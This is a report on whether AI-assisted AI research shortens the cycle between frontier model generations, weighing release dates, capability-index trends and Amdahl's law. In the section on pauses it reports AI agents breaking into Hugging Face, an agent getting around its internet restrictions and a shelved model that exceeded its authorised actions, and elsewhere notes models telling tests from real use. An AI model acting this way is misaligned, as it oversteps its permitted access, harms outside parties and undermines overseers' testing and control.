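# Whether AI-accelerated AI research shortens the cycle between model generations, and what evidence would show it

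## What a faster cycle means and how it differs from faster progress

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build most of them, and now use their current models to help develop the next ones. The models write code, run experiments, filter training data and grade other models' answers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, found that researchers often use a new model in this way before its public release. This help could make the next model arrive sooner or make it better. A laboratory can get either result without the other, and the phrase "AI is speeding up AI" covers both.

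### An old idea with too many meanings

The idea goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did not say how long each round of design would take. He also expected that until such a machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers working closely together, which is closer to how AI laboratories work today.

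Later writers renamed the process "recursive self-improvement", a term that now has several meanings. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, list three. Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human involvement. No company yet meets the strictest definition, though the loosest includes every company whose programmers use a coding assistant.

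"Recursive self-improvement" can mean different things even in accounts of the same company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and described this as recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and added, "We are not there yet". Both statements can be true because they use the term differently. According to Cunningham's (2026) *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later distinguished a "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate very different ambitions.

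None of these senses has a unit, so the term cannot serve as a measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid it as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in people, compute (computing power) or other outside inputs. They also point out that even full automation need not lead to Good's explosion, since new ideas may become harder to find. A laboratory could shorten its cycle by a third, or double its rate of progress, without coming close to self-sustaining acceleration, so these smaller changes need separate measures.

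### How a laboratory makes a model

Work on a new model begins with research, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides into thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Many of the experiments train small models, which need little enough compute that researchers can try a lot of them. AI tools help most with the code, but they also have some use in choosing ideas. The paper cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

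The laboratory then commits to a final training run, using the design its research settled on. The main part is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a vast body of text and other data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. AI agents cannot make the chips run faster, but they can help reduce the time the chips sit idle. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude traced the fault to one debugging flag in about two hours, while the company would have expected the work to take two to three days. AI can also make the training code more efficient, but this does not necessarily shorten the cycle. A laboratory whose code runs twice as fast can finish the run in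 half the time, or train on twice as much data in the same time.

Developers then refine the raw model in post-training, using worked examples, human ratings and practice tasks that reward correct answers. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. Bengio and colleagues class this stage as highly labour-intensive, which makes it a natural place to use AI. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built alone.

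Before release, developers test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. AI tools can search for patterns in the logs of many test runs. But Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so better tools do not necessarily shorten testing. Release also requires software around the model, such as a chat interface, filters and web access. Coding assistants help developers build this software much as they do at any software firm.

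In practice the stages overlap, and developers return to earlier ones. They also keep adjusting a model after release, often by fine-tuning it further, without repeating all of pre-training. A new version number may therefore mark a complete cycle or only its last few steps.

### Cycle time, release interval and rate of gain

Cycle time is the time from starting work on a model to having it ready for release. The release interval is the time between two releases. The rate of capability gain is the rise in some capability measure per year, however many models it took. An identity ties the rate to the releases:

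gain per year = gain per generation × generations per year

A generation here is a new main model from one developer. For example, a developer might release one a year, each scoring 12 points higher than the last on some index. These numbers are invented, as are the other example figures for cycles and points below.

| Case | Generations per year | Gain per generation | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
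| Starting point | 1 | 12 points | 12 points |
| Interval halved, step halved | 2 | 6 points | 12 points |
| Interval unchanged, step doubled | 1 | 24 points | 24 points |
| Interval halved, step unchanged | 2 | 12 points | 24 points |

A laboratory that halves both the time between model generations and the improvement each one brings releases models twice as often but progresses no faster. If it instead kept releasing models yearly and doubled the improvement in each, its rate of progress would double, but a list of release dates would not show the change.

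The rate of progress can be defined without reference to releases. For a forecasting survey, METR (2025) used growth in "effective compute", the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up an older model's compute, using the methods of its day, to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its methods needed only half as much for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute grew by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, whether through two large releases or twenty small ones.

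The release interval can also differ from the cycle time. Suppose a laboratory has one team, which starts a model every January and finishes it twelve months later. If the laboratory hires a second team that works from July to July, it will release a model every six months, though each model still takes twelve months to make. Whether capabilities improve faster depends on whether two teams discover more than one did. If both draw on the same discoveries, releases will probably come more often but each will be a smaller improvement.

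A company's development cycle can also shorten while the interval between its public releases grows. The company may finish a model early and hold it back, for safety reasons or because it wants to use the model for its own research first. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the lag between internal use and public release, because if automated research becomes a competitive advantage, a company has a motive to keep its best model to itself for longer.

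### Amdahl's law

How far could AI help shorten the cycle itself? Computer scientists have a rule for this, Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the total gain. If a fraction $p$ of the original time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A 12-month cycle might consist of 7 months of research, followed by 3 of training and then 2 of testing. If AI makes only the research four times faster, the research takes 1.75 months and the cycle takes 6.75, so the cycle is less than 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast research, training and testing would still take 5 months, so faster research alone could not make the cycle more than 2.4 times as fast.

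The laboratory could instead keep the 12-month cycle and fit what used to be 28 months of research into the usual 7. Over a year on the short cycle, it completes about 1.8 models, each with 7 months' worth of research at the old speed, or about 12 months' worth in total. On the 12-month cycle, it gets 28 months' worth. The short cycle produces less research because the laboratory spends the 5 fixed months on training and testing nearly twice a year.

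The contrast between a faster cycle and faster progress is less sharp in practice. Researchers keep working while a model trains, and extra research may bring diminishing returns. A shorter cycle also gives researchers a better model sooner, and rivals may force an early release. Still, a laboratory whose research has sped up a lot could have good reason to keep its release schedule unchanged, so stable release dates are weak evidence that AI is not helping.

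Amdahl's law also assumes that the division between fast and slow parts is fixed, and experts disagree about whether it will be. Some participants in the workshop expected AI to take over the slow parts one by one, while others expected researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. Anthropic's experience fits the first view a little. Human review became a bottleneck once AI was writing much more of the code. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, though the company does not claim that this has removed the bottleneck.

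### From AI use to a release date

Between a programmer opening a coding assistant and a new model going on sale lies a chain of quantities:

AI use → labour speed-up → research speed-up → algorithmic efficiency → capability → release date

Labour speed-up means how much faster or more productive a person is with AI than without it. Heavy use of AI does not guarantee a large speed-up. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and says its staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. This work may be useful, but it raises output without advancing the main project proportionally.

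Research speed-up is how much faster AI research as a whole advances with AI help than it would without it, given the same people and compute. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers about a scenario with abundant AI labour, and they expected the running time of experiments to remain a constraint.

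Faster research should then raise algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Capability depends on both efficiency and training compute, so it can rise steeply just because a company bought more chips. Finally, how capability affects the release date depends on decisions about safety, price and competition.

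*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an online essay, gives a rough calculation of how much overall AI progress speeds up when research labour does. It assumes that software accounts for two fifths of AI progress, that AI triples the pace of research labour, and that a shortage of compute removes a quarter of the added pace. Software then advances 2.5 times as fast as before. The other three fifths of progress continue at the old rate, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6, or 1.6 times the old one. It would be 1.8 times if the shortage removed none of the added pace, and 1.4 times if it removed half. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a threefold gain reported in a staff survey would be compatible with a much smaller change in the rate of progress. It does not show when the next model would be released.

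### The missing comparison

The right way to measure a speed-up from AI is to compare a laboratory with the same laboratory working without AI help, with the same people and compute. Nobody can observe that second case. The easy substitute is the laboratory's own past, but it also had fewer staff, fewer chips and a different set of unsolved problems then.

The substitute can understate or overstate AI's contribution. Suppose that capability rises by 12 points a year for several years while AI use climbs. AI may still have sped up progress. If the easy improvements were running out, progress without AI might have dropped to 8 points a year, and AI would have made it 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this possibility, noting that greater automation may simply be what it takes to maintain the current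 pace. Now suppose instead that progress rises from 12 points a year to 18 in the same year that the company triples its compute. The trend line would look the same whether AI help accounted for all of the increase or none of it. METR's threefold acceleration in effective compute has the same limitation. It counts larger spending and better methods together, so a large enough building programme could meet the definition with no AI help in the research.

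## Release dates from GPT-4 to GPT-6 and from Claude 3 to Claude 5

Release dates are the simplest evidence on whether AI is shortening the development cycle. Anyone can check them, and they go back to a time when AI wrote little of the laboratories' code. But they show the time between releases rather than the length of the development cycle, and the trend depends heavily on which releases one counts.

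### Whole-number versions

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes release dates alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number per model. The table below includes only whole-number versions of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Days since previous | Gain in points | Gain per year |
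|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 877 | 23.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 392 | 17 | 15.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | 448 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 428 | 18.6 | 15.8 |

OpenAI's releases became 2.2 times as frequent, but each new model brought a smaller improvement than the last, so its yearly gain rose only by a factor of 1.6. Release dates alone therefore overstate how much OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's release interval barely changed, and its yearly gain rose slightly because its second improvement was larger than its first. Both companies ended up gaining about 16 points a year.

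The scores are less exact than the dates. All but one come from data that Epoch accessed on 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Astra's score of 167 comes from a later edition of the index, and scores shift between editions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5 in the September data but 161.0 in the data behind an earlier Epoch AI analysis. If Astra's score were 1.5 points too high, OpenAI's recent gain would be 14.4 points a year instead of 15.8. GPT-4's score is more uncertain, with a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1. OpenAI's yearly gain still appears to have increased, because even the lower end of that range would put the earlier gain at 12.2 points a year.

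The evidence for a rise at Anthropic is weaker. Opus 4's score has a 90% range of 140.9 to 144.5. If the score were at the top of that range, the yearly gain would have been almost the same before and after Opus 4, at a little under 15 points.

Even a real rise in the yearly gain may have a cause other than AI doing research. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

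### How much depends on the name

The result depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. In December 2024 it released o1, an early reasoning model, which scored 142.7. That is 16.5 points above GPT-4, the same improvement that Anthropic made between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, the two intervals would have been 644 and 625 days, and the large shortening would have disappeared. The yearly gain would still have risen, from 9.3 to 14.2 points.

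OpenAI's version numbers did not closely follow its best scores. GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 but scored 5 points lower. OpenAI's o3-pro had reached 147.5 before GPT-5 was released, so GPT-5 raised the company's best score by only 2.5 points. GPT-6 Astra brought a larger gain, scoring about 5 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

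The nearly constant Claude interval depends just as much on what counts as a new generation and as a release. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, 45 days before Opus 5, and scored slightly higher. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes Fable and Mythos as the names of Anthropic's most powerful models. If Fable 5 marks the start of the fifth generation, the second interval is 383 days instead of 428. Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and partners were using it before any public release (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Counting from that announcement would cut the interval to about eleven months, about a quarter less than 428 days.

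Whole-number version changes are meaningful. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. But the table has only two intervals for each company, so renaming a single model can change the trend.

### Point releases

Whole-number versions also leave out most of the releases. Epoch lists no Opus model in the 448 days between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5 it lists five (Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), which reduces the average gap between Opus models to 71 days. This change is far larger than any in the whole-number dates.

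Score gains between these models varied a lot. Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 points more than Opus 4.1, Opus 4.6 added another 5.0, and Opus 4.7 added about 1. Although Opus 5 has a new whole version number, it scored 3.9 points more than Opus 4.8, a smaller gain than those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The error ranges of neighbouring models often overlap, so any single gain is uncertain, but the scores give little reason to treat Opus 5 as a full generation and Opus 4.5 as a minor update.

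OpenAI followed GPT-5 with versions 5.1 to 5.6 in under a year. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower on the index than GPT-5. The gaps between releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra were 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days. If AI help were steadily shortening the work behind each release, one might expect these gaps to shrink over the year, but they did not shrink after the first.

A new version number may mark only another round of post-training on the same base model, so a laboratory can release models more often without shortening the cycle between generations. Companies rarely disclose which models share a base, so outsiders cannot tell how many complete cycles a list of versions represents. Sometimes two names even refer to the same model. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

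Segreto (2026) argues in *The Release Clock* that the switch to point releases can shorten the gap between releases only once. Laboratories used to save their improvements for a large annual release, then started shipping them in smaller pieces. Halving the gap again, he says, will take something new, such as faster training runs or research that automates itself. If he is right, the shorter gaps in 2025 are weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, and continued shortening after the switch would be stronger evidence.

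### Counting every release

Segreto counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026, treating a family of models launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first part of 2026. As he points out, much of this drop comes from more companies entering the market. For example, if eight companies each release a model every two months, a new model appears about once a week, even if none of them has sped up.

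Segreto's figures for single companies avoid that problem. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. But a company can also shorten its average gap by adding product lines, because several lines together can produce a release every month even if each takes much longer to update. Epoch lists six Anthropic models between 5 February and 30 June 2026, which also gives an average gap of 29 days. Three were Opus models, two were from the smaller Sonnet line and one was Fable 5.

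SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) starts from a prediction by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that if even weak AI self-improvement is possible, the laboratories that have it should release products faster over time. He suggested that this was already happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. SwiftAlerts counted flagship models and major new versions but not point releases. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had released six in a year and OpenAI five. Over the period studied, Anthropic's rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's rate stayed nearly flat until a burst of releases in 2026, and that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stayed steady.

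Comparing laboratories with each other is better in principle than comparing one laboratory with its own past, since industry-wide changes should show up at all of them. However, the release counts are too unreliable to support a strong conclusion. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases but lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 among the models it included. It reports that Google's releases sped up in 2026, while Segreto reports that Google's average gap between releases grew longer that year. Both also claim that Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch's table includes Meta's Muse Spark from April 2026, with a score close to that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

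A wider definition changes the totals even more. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) includes 84 releases from ten developers in 2025, compared with Segreto's count of 24 from seven. Software compiled Keenable's report from public lists without human review.

### Counting only the record-setters

One way to exclude minor releases is to count only models that set a new record. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from the same analysis that the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

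Epoch's September data also contain 17 record-setting models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI built twelve of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. In eight of the 17 cases, an OpenAI model took the record from another OpenAI model. The count therefore reflects OpenAI's frequent releases as well as competition between companies.

These stays at the top have not become clearly shorter since early 2024. Between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5, sixteen models took the lead and lost it. The median stay was about 48 days for both the first eight and the last eight. The average fell from 58 days to about 46 because the earlier group included a few long leads. Fable 5 then stayed longer than the median, and still held first place when Epoch accessed its data on 1 September, twelve weeks after release. GPT-4 contrasts strikingly with every model after it, and The Decoder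 calls it an outlier at launch.

A new record can also be very small. The 17 changes raised the top score by about 36 points in total, an average of 2.1 each, while the 90% range for a recent model such as GPT-5.5 Pro is about 6 points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead of Fable 5 in the data behind Epoch's earlier analysis and narrowly behind it in the September data, although neither model had changed.

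Competition could shorten release intervals even without faster research. When rivals overtake each other every few weeks, a company that waits for a larger improvement risks losing customers. Segreto expects this pressure to keep releases frequent. It gives companies a reason to ship finished work sooner and in smaller pieces, so it is impossible to tell from release dates alone whether competition or AI help shortened the intervals.

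### More staff and more computing power

Laboratories have also grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With more chips and staff, a company can run more experiments and more overlapping projects. The overlap alone can shorten the time between releases.

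This also matters for Mollick's comparison. SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern as AI self-improvement. To separate the effect of funding from that of AI self-improvement, one would need to know whether the laboratories that did not speed up had also increased their spending this fast.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how hard it is to infer causes from release dates. The newsletter Latent Space called it OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's programme of huge data centres. Its arrival 392 days after GPT-5 could have been because AI agents did more of the work, because OpenAI had far more computing power, or both.

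### Pauses and shelved models

Safety decisions can delay releases. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It released Astra six days later.

If the two-week pause delayed Astra by its full length, the interval since GPT-5 would have been 378 days without it, not 392. That difference is small between whole-number versions, but the same delay would be a quarter of the average gap between point releases, which was 56 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

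In a more serious interruption in September, OpenAI paused further training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that the GPT-6 generation began with Astra in September, followed a few weeks later by GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and then by version 6.2 of both. Astra therefore had no public 6.1 version, and 75 days separated its 6 and 6.2 releases. An October release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have split this into two much shorter gaps. OpenAI had developed that model far enough to test it and plan a launch, so the longer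 gap does not mean that development had slowed.

Gangwar notes that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A withdrawal doesn't change a model's first release date, but it makes that date a poorer guide to when people could use the model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Both were point releases, and much of the improvement was in cost and speed. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic also lowered its price, and says that Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

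By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores. But Epoch AI had changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so if the new scores were added to the table of whole-number versions, differences between scores could partly reflect the new method rather than the models.

OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, its category for a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI. It is the company's first public model with that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Any help the model gives OpenAI's researchers can affect only the release dates of later models.

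## The rise in the rate of capability gain since 2024

The rate of capability gain is a better place to look for an effect of AI help than release dates alone, which do not show how much models improve. By several measures, this rate roughly doubled in 2024. That was probably too early for AI help to be the cause, and there is little evidence of a second rise since.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

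A single benchmark cannot track many years of progress, because it starts out too hard for every model and ends up too easy. The ECI gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 150 would score 50% on it, a model at 155 would score 73%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 165 would score 95%. Each model is 5 points more capable than the last, but the gain in the benchmark score shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7.

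Epoch estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together from all the results, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark and models B and C on another, B's results link A to C. Because the estimates are joint, an old model's score can change when Epoch adds new results, even if nobody has retested that model.

Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningful. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model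 completes with a 50% success rate. A constant rate of increase in ECI scores therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do.

The even spacing of the scale depends on the assumed curve, so a bend in the trend could partly be an artefact of the scale. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Developers can train models with particular benchmarks in mind, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate some scores. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that a model's score depends on the subject tested. Claude models would rank higher if the index included more software benchmarks.

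### Epoch's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, then fitted eight curves to each measure.

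| Curve | How the rate of progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Single line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | Constant, or changes once at a date chosen to fit the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
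| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves on their predictions, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve ranked first, though it describes this check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

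More frequent releases could have distorted the result. Suppose a company's research advances by a steady 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average 6 points behind its research, because the gap grows from 0 to 12 points between releases. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point. The best public score then rises an extra 5.5 points or so around the switch, even though the research has not sped up. To avoid this, Epoch drew straight lines between successive record scores and read off a value for each day. It also ran the analysis on record-setting models alone, on the main numbered releases, and on each day's best available score. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

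Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI with data up to 1 September 2026 and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gained 6. In September 2024, the gap between the two lines was almost 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

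If better models were making research ever faster, the rate of capability gain should keep climbing, as it does on the exponential and hyperbolic curves. A trend of two straight lines looks more like the result of a single change in how laboratories build models. But the April study cannot show which pattern is correct, because several of the steadily accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. It was also poorly suited to detecting a gradual slowdown, since Epoch did not let any of the smooth curves flatten.

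WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

Models improved quickly on WeirdML, but the rate of improvement did not increase. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's creator estimates that the time horizon on its tasks grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's because METR uses experienced contractors' working times as its baseline, while *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a median AI researcher working without AI help.

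The exception is a reason not to generalise too far from the three measures that accelerated, which lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on these areas, where a computer can easily check an answer. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Whether AI help caused the 2024 rise

An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted two connected lines to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The date is uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. That whole range is before September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. The estimate may be early because Epoch required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, connected lines could only approximate the jump by bending beforehand.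 The same analysis found a break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, after which they grew 40% faster.

On either date, AI models could do little research on their own. GPT-4 Turbo, released on 9 April 2024, had a time horizon of under 7 minutes on METR's original task suite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 19 minutes in June, and o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September. Laboratories could still have used them for smaller jobs, such as filtering data or suggesting lines of code. But this help probably did not nearly double the rate of progress, because the best models usually failed at tasks that took a skilled person an hour.

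Sceptics of AI-driven acceleration can argue that AI help came too late to explain the faster capability gains. If researchers only began to get substantial help from coding agents built on models like Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the acceleration began almost 18 months before they had that help.

A better explanation is that laboratories made several changes within a few months of each other. They did much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards correct answers. They also turned to reasoning models and gave them more computing power to use when answering. Epoch cannot separate the effects of these changes, but all of them coincide with the acceleration.

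Evidence from 2025 also suggests that the new methods mattered. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that, within that year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25%. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The paper says these gains came largely without larger training runs. Human researchers could have developed the new methods with little AI help, so a future doubling in the rate would not by itself show that AI was speeding up research either.

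The boost from these methods may also be temporary. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training budget, a laboratory can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it takes half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that laboratories had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million times while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. Cost also limits longer reasoning, because it makes every answer more expensive.

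*METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months, but forecasts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. In one of its scenarios, the doubling time returns to 7 months by the end of 2026.

The ECI showed no such slowdown through the summer of 2026. Easy scaling may have lasted longer than expected, or new data centres may have supplied the extra compute needed. AI help could also have grown just as the easy gains ran out. In that case, AI would have sped up research even though the trend line stayed straight.

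### Whether the rate has risen again

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI progress had become "drastically faster". Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, replied that models had become more capable but were not improving any faster. New models keep setting records even when progress follows a straight trend line, so higher scores alone do not show that progress has sped up.

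Whether the ECI shows progress speeding up depends on the starting point. Progress in 2026 was more than twice as fast as in 2023, but about as fast as in 2025. The top score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the spread of coding agents had greatly sped up research, the second rate should have been clearly higher, unless something else was slowing progress down.

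The 90% range for Fable 5's score is 159.3 to 165.8, so the rate after GPT-5 could have been between 11 and 19 points a year. A second doubling is therefore very unlikely, but the rate could have risen by a quarter without the calculation showing it.

The release of GPT-6 Astra was a small test of the trend. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data from before the release, projected a top score of 165.3 on release day, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which was about six weeks ahead of the line but well within that range.

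As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can see unreleased models, so he may know things that the public data do not show. A change that began inside the company in the summer might not appear in the index for months. Anthropic had already run a formal test for a doubled pace on one possible break, the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview.

The models released in November do not yet show whether capability is growing faster than Epoch's September trend line. That trend line projected a score of about 168 for 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, with an upper limit of about 174. A score above that limit would have suggested a faster rate, but the new scores come from the revised index, so they cannot properly test the old forecast.

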